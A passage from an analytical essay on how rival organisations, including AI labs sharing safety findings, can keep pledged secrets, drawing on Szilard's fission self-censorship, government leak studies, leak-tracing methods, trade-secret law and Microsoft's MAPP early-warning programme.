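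In a letter of 19 April, Joliot told Szilard that he agreed with a pact in principle, but it would work only if it covered every laboratory likely to take up the question. He also pointed out that scientific journals and newspapers were already explaining how much energy fission might release. He said these were his only objections.

Weart, drawing partly on what Joliot's colleagues recalled much later, adds several more reasons. The French feared that others would publish first and that they would then struggle to raise money for nuclear power, which seemed much closer than a bomb. They also doubted that everyone would obey a pact whose only visible backers were two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. Joliot may have left these reasons out of his letter to be polite, or his colleagues may have later exaggerated their importance. The explanations fit together, though, since a scientist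 who expects others to publish has more reason to hurry.

OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Department of Energy history, reports that self-censorship largely collapsed when Joliot refused to cooperate. Szilard also blamed a misunderstanding at Columbia, where George Pegram, the head of the physics department, had to decide whether to release the papers. Szilard had told the results to Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist at the University of Illinois, who promised to keep them secret. When Rabi visited Illinois, he found that Goldhaber knew the results and concluded that the secret was out. But Goldhaber had discussed them with him only because Rabi was part of the Columbia group. A list of everyone in the pact could have kept Rabi from mistaking a permitted disclosure for a leak.

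The *Physical Review* printed the Columbia papers on 15 April, two weeks later than first planned. After the French estimate appeared, physicists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the War Office about the possibilities of uranium, and in Britain George Thomson decided to warn his government.

### A committee of physicists

Szilard did not give up, and in July 1939 he told Joliot that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up and that physicists might still form "a sort of second line of defense". When war broke out in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany began withholding their work on fission, but Americans could still publish freely.

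A paper by Joliot's team in France, dated October 1939, reached Szilard early in 1940 and gave him the kind of advantage he had predicted. Neutrons split uranium more readily when a material called a moderator slows them down. Joliot's team had used water, and Szilard worked out from their results that uranium and water came very close to sustaining a chain reaction. He concluded that graphite, a form of carbon, would probably work instead.

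In February he sent the *Physical Review* a paper on a graphite reactor and asked the editor not to print it yet. He also used the paper to pressure the government, which had shown little interest in his work. As he recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*, he planned to publish unless officials asked him not to and agreed to act. Albert Einstein passed on the warning in a letter that went to President Roosevelt.

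That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs and found that it absorbs very few, which made it a good moderator. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the figure secret. Fermi lost his temper, but this time Pegram sided with Szilard, and Fermi did not publish. In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element, now known as plutonium, that would also undergo fission. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publication.

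On 15 June, the *Physical Review* published a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the process Turner described. They had not connected their work on new elements with the fission problem, so they did not recognize that they had a result to keep secret.

Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, had just found a way around this difficulty. As chairman of a uranium subcommittee at the National Research Council, he wrote to journal editors and asked them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee circulated each paper by mail, released the harmless ones and restricted the rest to a few researchers. Breit expected to publish those papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit. The editors agreed, and within a few weeks the committee controlled American publication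 on fission. The government took no part. When Szilard raised the question at an official meeting in April, an admiral had suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

| | Spring 1939 | Summer 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Laboratories in four countries had to agree, and the French refused | American editors had to agree; war had already restricted publication in Britain, France and Germany |
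| Referee | None; each group judged its own papers | Breit's committee judged every paper that editors sent it |
| Priority | Journals would record the date of arrival | The same, with a plan for later publication and public credit |
| War | Widely expected | Under way, with France close to defeat |

Weisskopf's cable had offered to protect priority in 1939, and that was not enough by itself. Such protection does reduce what scientists lose by staying silent. In the earlier example, if a dated manuscript preserves 4 of the 5 points of credit, members will stay silent even when there are as many as six outsiders, instead of only one. But an unpublished manuscript would not have helped Joliot raise money. Szilard also saw that it would do little for young physicists who were not yet well known, and he proposed paying them something extra for not publishing.

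Under Breit's system, McMillan and Abelson would not have needed to see the danger in their own work if an editor saw it. Editors also had an advantage over Szilard because nearly all important American physics papers passed through their offices, while he had to approach laboratories one by one.

The war probably mattered most. It removed most of the foreign rivals who might have published first, and it changed the minds of people who disliked censorship. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Because the war, the referee and the promise of credit all came within a year, it's hard to be sure how well the committee would have worked in peacetime.

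### Did the graphite secret slow Germany?

Weart thinks that publishing the graphite figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. In a report dated January 1941, the German physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. Boron absorbs neutrons very strongly, and traces of it in the graphite probably explain the mistake. The German project then relied on heavy water, a scarce moderator that it never got enough of. A much lower figure from Fermi's laboratory would have given the Germans a good reason to check their measurement.

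The historian Mark Walker gives the error less weight in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989). Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, recognized the problem of impurities, but army officials judged that purifying graphite sufficiently would cost too much, and heavy water from Norway looked like the better choice. Early in 1942 the army also decided that nuclear weapons would not be ready in time to affect the war, and it gave up control of the project.

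If Walker is right, Fermi's figure would have confirmed what at least some of the Germans already suspected, but it would not have given them pure graphite or a larger budget. It could still have changed their plans, because confidence that a graphite reactor would work might have made the expense look worthwhile. But a working reactor would have been only one step towards a bomb. The evidence makes it plausible that the secret delayed a German reactor, but gives much weaker support to the idea that it prevented a German bomb.

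Withholding Turner's paper may have achieved less, because in July 1940 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker independently suggested to the German army that a reactor could produce a new element usable as an explosive.

Secrecy also left friendly scientists uninformed. The French physicists who escaped to England in 1940 favoured heavy water, and the British followed them in thinking carbon an unlikely choice. Fermi's figure could have corrected their view too. Szilard's original plan was meant to prevent this problem by having cooperating laboratories exchange manuscripts.

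### What the missing papers revealed

In 1940, the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without a neutron striking it. In 1942, while serving in the armed forces, he noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly inferred that the Americans had a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge him to restart Soviet research, according to a review of the historian David Holloway's work in The New York Review of Books.

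How much an outsider can learn from silence depends on what else could explain it. Suppose Flerov thought there was a 20% chance of a secret American project, and that the papers had a 90% chance of disappearing if there was one and a 5% chance if there wasn't. Their disappearance would then raise his estimate to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.04), or about 82%. But wartime physicists might also stop publishing because they had gone to work on radar. If that made the chance of silence without a project 50%, his estimate would rise only to about 31%.

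Flerov had already argued at a seminar in Kazan for restarting nuclear research when he noticed the missing papers, so their disappearance strengthened a view he held. It's doubtful that his letter achieved much. Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* notes that Stalin may never have seen it. Spies could also supply much better evidence of a Western nuclear project than missing papers could, and according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the authorities recalled Flerov from the front in 1943 because intelligence had confirmed that the West was working on one.

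*Time* reported that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council had publicly announced "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications. A rule covering every science could have concealed which subject was sensitive, but the same report mentioned that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret and that the *Physical Review* now appeared once a month instead of twice.

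Withholding results still revealed less than publishing them would have. In February 1941 Maslov had argued in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* that a chain reaction was possible, drawing on recent, mostly foreign research. He had published physical results to build on, whereas Flerov could infer from the missing papers only that Americans probably had something to hide.

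The bomb itself was a far clearer signal, because it showed that such a weapon could be built, which physicists in 1939 could only guess. In autumn 1945 William Stephens and eight colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania set out to learn how it worked and publish the details, as Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts.

A could give itself away to C in a similar way. If A's researchers publish regularly on reward design and stop in the month A warns B, C can probably guess that the finding concerns reward design. A would be safer if it kept publishing harmless work on the subject, or if it had stopped publishing on a wider range of subjects well before it found anything.

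### Developers outside the Forum

The Frontier Model Forum's six members include neither Elon Musk's xAI nor any Chinese developer. The Forum asks less of its members than Szilard asked of Joliot, because its agreement does not appear to stop them from publishing their own discoveries. But a member that withholds a jailbreak therefore has no assurance that another member, let alone an outsider, will not publish the same one.

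It is unclear whether the Frontier Model Forum has begun the pilot with non-members that it announced in February 2026. The Forum did not name the companies it had in mind or say whether any were Chinese. It also hoped to share tools too sensitive for public release with the wider AI safety and security community, which might let some outsiders benefit from members' findings without joining the full exchange.

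## Who leaks, and why

Laboratory C might discover A's method for itself or hear about it from someone who promised to keep it secret. A and B cannot stop C's research, but they can choose whom to trust. Knowing who breaks such promises, and what they hope to gain, helps them choose.

### Three hard cases

*The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013), a study of leaks from the US government, uses a working definition of a leak as a targeted disclosure of confidential information to the press, made outside any formal process by an insider who expects to stay anonymous. This definition fits leaks from the US government but is too narrow for the pledge between A and B. B's engineer would also break that pledge by telling a friend at C or by revealing the information in a signed article.

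It is hard to say whether a briefing that an official's superiors approved counts as a leak. Journalists use the word "plant" for a disclosure that a government's leaders arranged, and Pozen added "pleak" for the many disclosures that are only partly authorized. To judge how far a disclosure was authorized, he asks how close the speaker is to the president, how much the president would want the information known, and whether the president would approve of this person releasing it in this way. A secretary of state who briefs a reporter on foreign policy scores fairly high on all three, unlike a soldier who sends a website 250,000 diplomatic cables.

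When rivals share secrets, a superior's approval matters much less in deciding whether a disclosure is a leak. B's chief executive can authorize his press office to reveal B's own secrets, but he cannot release B from its promise to A. If he approves a background briefing about A's finding, B has leaked it even though his staff followed orders.

The second hard case is a hint. A reporter can assemble a story from several remarks that are harmless on their own. An American admiral told Congress in 1980 that some apparent leaks were just good investigative reporting. Suppose one of the five recipients at B tells a reporter that she can't discuss reward design this month, and another mentions that he has cancelled his holiday to write a biology test. Neither has repeated A's warning, but the reporter may guess it. The first recipient leaked if she meant the reporter to guess, and the second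 was indiscreet if he was only grumbling about his holiday, but A will read the same story in either case.

The third hard case is a disclosure made for reasons of conscience, which breaks a promise that may not have deserved to be kept. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *What We Owe Whistleblowers*, American classification rules give decisive weight to security and none to informed public debate, and officials commonly classify documents that describe unlawful conduct. *Outlawing Leaks* points out that the same disclosure can both damage a nation and be indispensable to its democracy.

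### Six motives

In 1957 the US Army court-martialled Colonel John Nickerson for passing classified information about an Army missile to a newspaper columnist and others. The defence secretary had recently given control of longer-range missiles to the Air Force, and Nickerson wanted the decision reversed. He was trying to win an internal argument by bringing in outsiders. At B, a safety chief who has failed to delay a launch might be tempted to tell a reporter what A found.

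Other leaks are moves in a negotiation. In December 1935 the British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, and the French prime minister, Pierre Laval, secretly agreed to offer Italy much of Ethiopia in return for peace. French newspapers soon published the terms. The British public was outraged, Hoare resigned and the plan collapsed. Publicity can also make it harder for a government to compromise once it has roused its public. In 1798 President John Adams's administration gave Congress the XYZ papers, which recorded French agents' demands for a bribe from American envoys. Pozen cites this as an early plant, because the administration expected the papers to reach the public and increase support for war with France.

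Officials may also leak to get credit. After the press published details of secret American security programmes in 2012, Senator John McCain accused the administration of leaking them to make President Obama look like "a tough guy for elections". McCain had lost the 2008 election to Obama, so his accusation is weak evidence of the officials' motives. But Stephen Hess, whose 1984 list of motives many later writers have followed, thought the most common motive for leaking was the wish to feel important.

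Daniel Ellsberg wanted to warn the public. In 1971 he gave *The New York Times* a classified 7,000-page study of American decisions in Vietnam, but he held back four volumes on diplomacy because he thought their release would do serious harm. An engineer at A could be similarly selective, revealing that the new model helps with biological weapons without explaining how.

The motive is clearest when someone sells a secret. Pozen mentions a grand juror who went to prison in 2006 for leaking to an insider-trading ring. Other people reveal secrets by accident and gain nothing. In April 2009 Bob Quick, Britain's most senior counterterrorism officer, walked into Downing Street with a secret briefing note facing outwards under his arm. Photographers captured the note, the police had to bring forward a series of arrests, and Quick resigned the next day.

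One person can have several of these motives and be unaware of some. The mixture matters to A because threatening a penalty works much better against some motives than others. A threat might well have deterred the grand juror, but Ellsberg expected to go to prison and leaked anyway, and Quick did not know he was leaking.

### Do leaders want leaks to stop?

American presidents denounce leaks, but the government seldom prosecutes them. Pozen counted about a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the media in the 96 years after Congress passed the main law against them, the Espionage Act of 1917. Yet in a survey of senior officials in the mid-1980s, 42% of respondents said they had leaked to the press at least once. A Senate committee found 147 disclosures of classified information in eight newspapers in the first half of 1986 alone. Even among leaks that agencies reported to the Justice Department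 or that officials documented publicly, fewer than 0.3% led to an indictment.

Leakers are rarely prosecuted, and the usual explanation is that they are hard to catch and that a trial may expose more secrets. Pozen accepts this as part of the answer, but he found that agencies outside the intelligence services rarely report leaks to prosecutors at all. Agencies can also suspend or dismiss a leaker without a trial, but few do. Government auditors who looked at 68 leak investigations that the Defense Department conducted between 1975 and 1982 saw no sign that anyone had lost a position of trust. In 2000 President Clinton vetoed a bill that would have made it a crime to knowingly disclose any classified information.

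Pozen concluded that leaders tolerate leaks partly because they benefit from them. His main example is a series of news stories in which unnamed officials described a secret CIA drone campaign in Yemen and said that the Yemeni government had consented to it. If the White House approved the officials' conversations with reporters, it could defend the campaign to Americans without officially acknowledging it or embarrassing Yemen's leaders. But this works only while readers are unsure whether the White House was behind the stories.

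Unauthorized leaks make plants harder to spot. As Pozen puts it, "Plants need to be watered with leaks." In an invented example, 30 of every 100 anonymous disclosures are plants, so a reader who knows nothing else should put the chance that a given story is a plant at 30%. If a crackdown cuts the 70 unauthorized leaks to 10, the chance rises to 30 in 40, or 75%.

The political scientist Rahul Sagar replied in *Creaky Leviathan* (2013) that astute observers can often identify a plant by asking whose interests it serves. If 90% of plants flatter the president but only 20% of unauthorized leaks do, a reader who sees a flattering story can raise the estimated chance that it is a plant from 30% to about 66%, even without a crackdown on leaks. Tolerating leaks would then disguise plants less well than Pozen's argument requires. Sagar also noted that presidents may have the right to release whatever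 they like, in which case plants break no law and there is less lax enforcement to explain.

He put more weight on the obstacles. If prosecutors routinely demanded reporters' records, leakers would turn to publishers abroad, as Edward Snowden did when he gave National Security Agency files to *The Guardian*. When the Justice Department obtained the Associated Press's phone records after a story about a bomb plot, the newspaper industry condemned the department and did not criticize the story.

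Sagar is convincing about leaks that seriously harm the government, since it is hard to see what a president gained from Snowden's. Pozen is more convincing about the lack of ordinary workplace discipline, since such discipline requires no jury and attracts little publicity. Still, officials who don't punish leakers may be busy or timid rather than calculating. Pozen acknowledged that he could not directly establish what many of them intended, and most of his roughly two dozen interviewees spoke anonymously.

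Enforcement has since become harsher. The Obama administration brought eight of the cases Pozen counted, and American Constitution Society (2017) reported that the first Trump administration also intended to pursue leakers aggressively. Reality Winner, a junior contractor who sent a news site one intelligence report, was sentenced to more than five years in prison in 2018, and Jack Teixeira, a junior air national guardsman who posted secret documents in an online chat group, to 15 years in 2024. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director who gave his biographer notebooks full of classified material, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour in 2015 and got probation. Pozen had predicted that enforcement would stay rare and that top officials would resist any crackdown that reached them. These cases fit the second prediction better than the first, though a few prosecutions a year would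 still be a tiny share of all leaks.

The argument is more worrying when the secret belongs to a rival. A government that tolerates leaks of its own secrets bears most of the damage, which gives it some reason to set limits. If B's managers tolerate a leak of A's finding, A bears the damage and B may benefit. B's promise to investigate its staff for leaking A's secrets is therefore less reliable than a similar promise about B's own secrets.

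### The arithmetic of a growing circle

The earlier calculation for B's five recipients works for a circle of any size. If each of n people has a chance q of leaking a secret in a given year, whatever the others do, they all stay silent with probability (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>. The secret therefore escapes with probability:

1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

With q at 0.5%, each person is very reliable, but the circle as a whole may not be:

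| People who know | Chance of a leak within one year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 12% |
| 20 | 10% | 39% |
| 200 | 63% | 99% |

If A will accept a yearly risk of no more than 10%, it can tell 21 people.

The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to leak, but Pozen reports that journalists and officials widely agree that leaders leak far more than their staff. Hudson Institute's *Secrecy, Leaks, and Selective Prosecution* makes the same point about White House aides and cabinet officials, and cites the highly classified information in Bob Woodward's books about presidents. If 10 of the 200 people are senior and have a 5% chance each of leaking, while the other 190 have about 0.26% each, the average is still 0.5% and the total risk hardly changes, at 64%. But if A excludes all 190 junior people, the risk falls only to 40%, whereas the simple formula gives 5% for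 a circle of ten.

The table also assumes that people decide independently whether to leak, which is doubtful because the same event can push many of them towards leaking at once. Suppose that nobody leaks in nine years out of ten, but that in the tenth a scandal gives everyone a 5% chance of leaking. Each person's average chance is again 0.5% a year. The chance of at least one leak in any one year is about 6% for 20 people and 10% for 200, so keeping the group small offers much less extra protection than the table suggests. In the year of the scandal, a leak from a group of 200 is almost certain, and about ten people would be expected to leak.

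One leak can also cause another. Officials answer a damaging story with a counter-leak, and someone who sees part of a secret in a newspaper may feel free to discuss the rest. A visible punishment can frighten everyone into silence for a while. The size of the circle may also change q, because a person on a list of 200 has less reason to fear being identified as the leaker than a person on a list of five.

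### Three laboratories in the news

The September 2026 talks among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show how little readers can learn about a source's motives from news coverage. OpenAI's Chris Lehane confirmed the talks at a briefing in Washington on 15 September. Business Today noted that The Information had already reported them, along with work on an industry standards body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* attributed details of the planned body to unnamed people. Claims Journal also reported on a bill in Congress that would let AI companies share some safety information without breaking antitrust law.

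| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| The three companies had been talking about safety for several weeks | Lehane, by name |
| Anthropic had proposed a limited antitrust waiver, which OpenAI thought unnecessary | Lehane, by name |
| The companies want to launch a standards body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early 2027 | "People familiar with the matter" |
| OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that such a body could not rely on the US government to lead | Unattributed account of an internal remark |
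| The antitrust bill had become part of the annual defence bill | One unnamed person |

The people who described the standards body might have been supporters who wanted to make it embarrassing for any company to withdraw, or opponents who hoped the words "without government oversight" would alarm regulators. A company might have approved the disclosure to see how Washington reacted, or an employee might have wanted to impress a reporter. Asking whose interests the story serves, as Sagar does, won't identify the motive if each of these would have produced much the same article.

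It is unclear whether anyone broke a pledge, because the companies have not published any confidentiality terms for the talks. Lehane spoke openly, so his remarks are not a leak by Pozen's definition, but he revealed a proposal that Anthropic had made. If the companies had agreed to keep each other's proposals private and Anthropic had not consented to the disclosure, he would have broken the pledge, just as an anonymous source would have. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

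### The case for a closed door

Companies and governments often defend secret talks by arguing that negotiators bargain more frankly in private. David Stasavage's *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004) uses game theory to compare talks that the public can watch with talks in which it sees only the result. A negotiator usually knows more than the people she represents about which deals are possible, and they cannot be sure that she shares their aims. If they are watching, an offer to compromise may look disloyal, so she may take a harder line than she thinks wise. If both sides do this, the talks can fail. In private, a company's negotiator could admit that its safeguards had failed in order to get a rival's test results in return, which she would probably not do in front of the company's investors.

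*Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* finds a similar effect when employers are unsure how skilled their negotiators are. Less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively in public because they want their employers to think they can read the other side well.

An audience can also help a negotiator. *Open- versus closed-door negotiations* models a negotiator who represents a group that can end the talks if it sees the other side reject an offer. This makes the other side less willing to reject offers, so the group's negotiator can demand more. If A's board were watching and ready to walk out, B might concede sooner.

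The main argument against secrecy is that it hides bad deals as well as frank conversation. Members of the World Trade Organization can settle disputes in private consultations, and *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* argues that this lets two governments strike bargains at the expense of others. A and B might similarly agree to warn each other but not C, or to keep quiet about an incident that their customers would want to know about, and neither C nor the customers would be there to object.

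Making formal meetings public may not solve this problem. *Negotiating with your mouth full*, which examines three decades of talks in the Council of the European Union, argues that public meetings give negotiators reason to move sensitive subjects to informal settings, such as breaks, where the public can't see the bargaining.

Leaks also weaken the case for secrecy because a negotiator who expects her offers to reach the press will posture as she would in public talks. She can reasonably expect leaks if 200 people are following the talks. Limiting that number to 20 would let her be more candid, but fewer people could notice a bad deal. A and B could keep their offers confidential and publish the final agreement. C could then challenge the published terms, but not any side understanding that A and B left out.

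## Tools for enforcing a pledge

Telling fewer people lowers the risk of a leak, but A also wants the people it tells to have a reason to keep quiet. A can raise the chance of catching a breach, increase the penalty for getting caught, or make a breach less valuable.

If one of these tools is weak, the others have to be stronger. In the earlier example of an honest leader and a tempted laggard, B gained an extra 8 by breaking the pledge and lost about 4.7 if A found out and stopped sharing. If A always found out, a fine of about 3.3 would be enough to keep B honest. If A found out half the time, the fine would have to be about 11.3, and if A found out one time in ten, about 75. A less detailed warning that cut B's extra gain to 6 would lower the fine in the one-in-ten case to about 55, which is still far more than B stands to gain.

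### Finding the source

The simplest tool that helps detect a leaker is a log of who opened, copied or printed a file. After a news site obtained the intelligence report that Reality Winner leaked in 2017, the National Security Agency checked its records and found that six people had printed it. Of the six, only Winner had emailed the news site from her work computer.

The log reduced the number of suspects to six, and investigators then used the emails to identify Winner. If she had read the report on a screen and described it to a reporter in person, the log would have been much less useful. Logs also fail when colleagues share a password, or when hundreds of people open the file for good reasons. In addition, B keeps the logs on its own computers and might not want to hand them over to A. A can avoid this by letting B's five recipients read the warning only on a system that A runs, though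 they can still photograph the screen.

A can also give each recipient a slightly different copy. If the warning has ten places where either of two wordings would do, A can produce 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, distinct versions. If a newspaper prints the text, A can compare the wording with its list to see whose copy leaked. But if the newspaper quotes a passage that includes only two of the ten places, that passage has at most four versions, so at least two of the five recipients will have received the same one. A reporter who paraphrases the warning removes the differences in wording that A needs to trace the leak.

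Recipients can also defeat the marks that distinguish their copies by comparing the copies and mixing the versions wherever they differ. Mathematicians have designed marking codes that still identify at least one of the colluders. In 2003 Gábor Tardos showed that the number of marks such a code needs grows roughly with the square of the number of colluders. That many marks can fit in a data file with thousands of entries but not in a two-page warning.

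A planted detail can survive retelling because it is part of the content. In 2019 Coleen Rooney, the wife of an English footballer, suspected someone was passing stories from her private Instagram account to *The Sun*. She hid her posts from every account except Rebekah Vardy's and posted invented stories, which the newspaper then printed. Vardy denied responsibility and sued for libel. The trap had identified only an account, and it took a trial to establish who was behind the leaks. The High Court ruled in 2022 that Rooney's accusation was substantially true, though the judge thought Vardy's agent, who had access to the account, had probably passed on the stories with Vardy's knowledge.

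Planting false details in a safety warning is riskier. If A changes a reward setting in a copy sent to B, B may build a test that misses the danger. A would do better to vary a detail that doesn't matter, such as a test's nickname, though B may still be offended if it finds out.

Developers can plant a marker in data to find out whether someone has trained a model on it. BIG-bench, a large collection of test questions for language models, has a long unique code in its files so that developers can filter them out of training data. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, its training data almost certainly included either the files or a page that quoted the code. A could mark the biology questions it gives B in the same way, although B could delete the code before training. A also couldn't use the code to find out whether B's engineers had copied the reward change, since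 they could do that without using A's files.

Catching someone who breaks a pledge is only useful if A can then act on it. Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics, arranged straight and curly apostrophes in its lyrics to spell "red handed" in Morse code, and found the same pattern in lyrics displayed by Google. In 2019 it sued Google for breaching Genius's terms of service. Google said the lyrics came from a supplier. Federal courts dismissed the claim without deciding who had copied the lyrics, because Genius did not own the copyright in them and could not use a contract to bypass copyright law.

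### What a court can do

A's most direct claim against B would be for breach of contract. A would have to show that B accepted the duty, broke it and caused a loss, and the court would then award roughly the amount A lost. The loss from a leaked training method is hard to value, so the agreement may set the damages in advance. American courts generally enforce such a sum if it was a reasonable forecast of the harm, but not if it was meant as a punishment.

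The rule against penalties makes agreed damages a weak deterrent when leaks are hard to trace. If A would lose 10 from a leak by B and can prove only one such leak in ten, B would have to pay 100 for each proven leak for its expected payment to match A's loss. A judge could easily regard 100 as a penalty.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allows the owner of a trade secret to sue in US federal court. The information must have economic value because others do not know it, and the owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Under the Act, unlike under a contract, A can sue laboratory C, which promised A nothing, if C knew or had reason to know that it was getting the secret through somebody's broken promise. C may still discover the method for itself. A court can award A's losses and any further profit the taker made. If the taker acted wilfully and maliciously, the court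 can award up to twice that amount in addition. It can also order the taker to stop using the secret, but it cannot keep an engineer out of a new job merely because of what she knows.

The reward change would probably qualify as a trade secret. It's less clear whether a failed safeguard or an embarrassing incident would, since A may gain little from keeping it secret other than avoiding criticism.

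A court can sometimes take away everything a person gained from a breach. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, broke a promise by publishing a book about the fall of Saigon without first submitting it for review. In 1980 the Supreme Court ordered him to hand his profits to the government, even though the government had not argued that the book contained classified information. This remedy works well for a book, whose earnings are easy to count, but B's earnings from a better chemistry model would depend on many things besides A's method.

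Proving who took a secret, and what they did with it, is often the hardest part of a case. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, sued Uber in 2017. Waymo's logs indicated that an engineer, Anthony Levandowski, had downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving to start a company that Uber bought. A supplier had also accidentally sent a Waymo employee a drawing of a circuit board that Uber was using. Waymo still had to show that Uber had used its secrets. The companies settled during the trial, and Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million. Uber's chief executive said he did not believe that any secrets had reached the company.

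A lawsuit can also draw attention to the secret it is meant to protect. Judges can seal documents and let only the lawyers read them, but A must still describe its secret precisely enough for B to defend itself. C can read in the newspaper that A is suing B over a training method, and may well guess the details. A and B could agree in advance to take disputes to a private arbitrator, but the arbitrator would ordinarily have no power over C.

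Money also cannot undo some of the harm. If B leaks the steps towards a biological weapon, the people most at risk will be outside the agreement, and A's loss might be quite small. Damages based on that loss would greatly understate the danger, so B would have too little reason to be careful.

A defendant abroad may be able to ignore the court. Motorola sued the Chinese radio maker Hytera in 2017 after three Motorola engineers in Malaysia took thousands of documents to Hytera. A jury awarded Motorola about $765 million in 2020. The award later shrank, but in 2024 an appeals court confirmed that the Defend Trade Secrets Act could cover Hytera's sales around the world, partly because Hytera had promoted the radios at American trade shows. Hytera had American business to lose, but a laboratory with no customers, staff or property in the United States would have much less reason to pay, and Chinese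 courts seldom enforce American judgments.

### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft has been able to punish a breach without going to court because it controls information its partners want. Attackers study the company's monthly software repairs to identify the flaws, then attack customers who have not yet installed the repairs. In 2008 Microsoft set up the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) to give the makers of antivirus and similar products a head start. Members sign a non-disclosure agreement. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations*, they received technical details of each flaw, instructions for triggering it, and proof-of-concept code, a small program that demonstrates an attack.

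In March 2012 Microsoft fixed a critical flaw in the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. Proof-of-concept code for exploiting the flaw appeared online within hours. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised the code as his own. He had given it to the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to manufacturers. The Initiative was "100% confident" that it was not the source of the leak, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Fingers Chinese Firewall/IPS Vendor In Windows Exploit Leak*. The code contained markers that Microsoft's security team used. Microsoft acknowledged that month that the code appeared to match what members of the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) had received, according to Softpedia's *Microsoft Blames MAPP Partner for Data Leak, Plans Better Control of Information*.

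In May, Microsoft's *MAPP Update* (2012) announced that the company had removed a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, from the programme for breaching its agreement. Microsoft also tightened its controls on what it sent to the other members. It did not explain how it had traced the leak to DPTech or why the firm had broken the agreement, and SecurityWeek reported that attempts to reach DPTech failed.

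The markers are good evidence that the code came through Microsoft, but they do not by themselves identify DPTech as the leaker, so outsiders have to rely on Microsoft's investigation for that. Its finding is credible because Microsoft had little reason to expel an innocent partner and admit that its programme had leaked. The evidence for a leak in 2025 is much weaker.

That July, hackers attacked organisations around the world through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft and others blamed at least some of the attacks on Beijing, which denied involvement. According to Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*, Microsoft had notified MAPP members about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, the day it first saw attempts to exploit them. Some experts thought a rogue member had most likely misused the warnings.

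The timing is suspicious, but attackers had other ways to learn of the flaws. A researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in Berlin in May, and others could have found the same weakness. Suppose that attackers who found it independently were equally likely to start on any of the 60 days up to 7 July. Fourteen of those days fall on or after the first notice, so the chance of that timing by coincidence was 23%. If a leak would certainly have produced the same timing, someone who initially put the chance of a leak at 20% should raise it to about 52%. That would justify an investigation but not an expulsion. Satter reported in August that Microsoft would not disclose the status of its own investigation.

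Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that from July Microsoft limited early warnings about software flaws for programme members in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, which would include China. About a dozen Chinese companies belonged to the programme. Microsoft would now send restricted members a general written description at the same time as the repair, instead of proof-of-concept code, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here*. Microsoft did not name the companies it had restricted.

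Chinese regulations that took effect in September 2021 require makers of network products to report flaws in those products to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. The regulations are less clear about security firms that learn of flaws in other companies' products. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, says many Chinese companies reportedly also submit flaws voluntarily to a database run by the Ministry of State Security in return for financial benefits. A non-disclosure agreement offers little protection if a member must pass warnings to its government or expects to profit from doing so, however honest its staff are.

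Experts disagree about how far Microsoft should have trusted these firms. In The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025), the researcher Mei Danowski says choosing two long-established Chinese security companies was reasonable if they were not under sanctions. Other experts told the outlet that Chinese security firms are more willing than others to take part in offensive hacking. Microsoft's contract forbids members from taking part in attacks.

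Microsoft raised the penalty for getting caught when it expelled DPTech. The 2025 limits instead reduced what a member could gain from a leak, since a vague description that arrives with the fix gives an attacker little head start. Microsoft also didn't have to prove who was guilty. But the limits hurt honest Chinese members as much as dishonest ones, and their customers may have to wait longer for protection.

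Expulsion also has less effect on people who already feel shut out. In 2026 a researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse published attack code for several Microsoft flaws before the company had repaired them. According to SC Media's *Microsoft denies legal action against researchers after slamming BlueHammer publisher* (2026), the researcher claimed to have tried to report flaws through the usual channel until Microsoft deleted the researcher's account, while Microsoft said that nobody had given it the details beforehand. Many researchers took Microsoft's mention of bringing cases against criminals as a threat to sue, which Microsoft then denied. If the researcher's claim is true, Microsoft could no longer threaten expulsion, which might have prevented the publication.

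A shorter embargo leaves less time to profit from a leak. Embargoes on disclosing software flaws typically last 90 days, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Condemns "Uncoordinated" Zero Day Disclosures* reports that some experts want much shorter ones now that AI tools find flaws so quickly.

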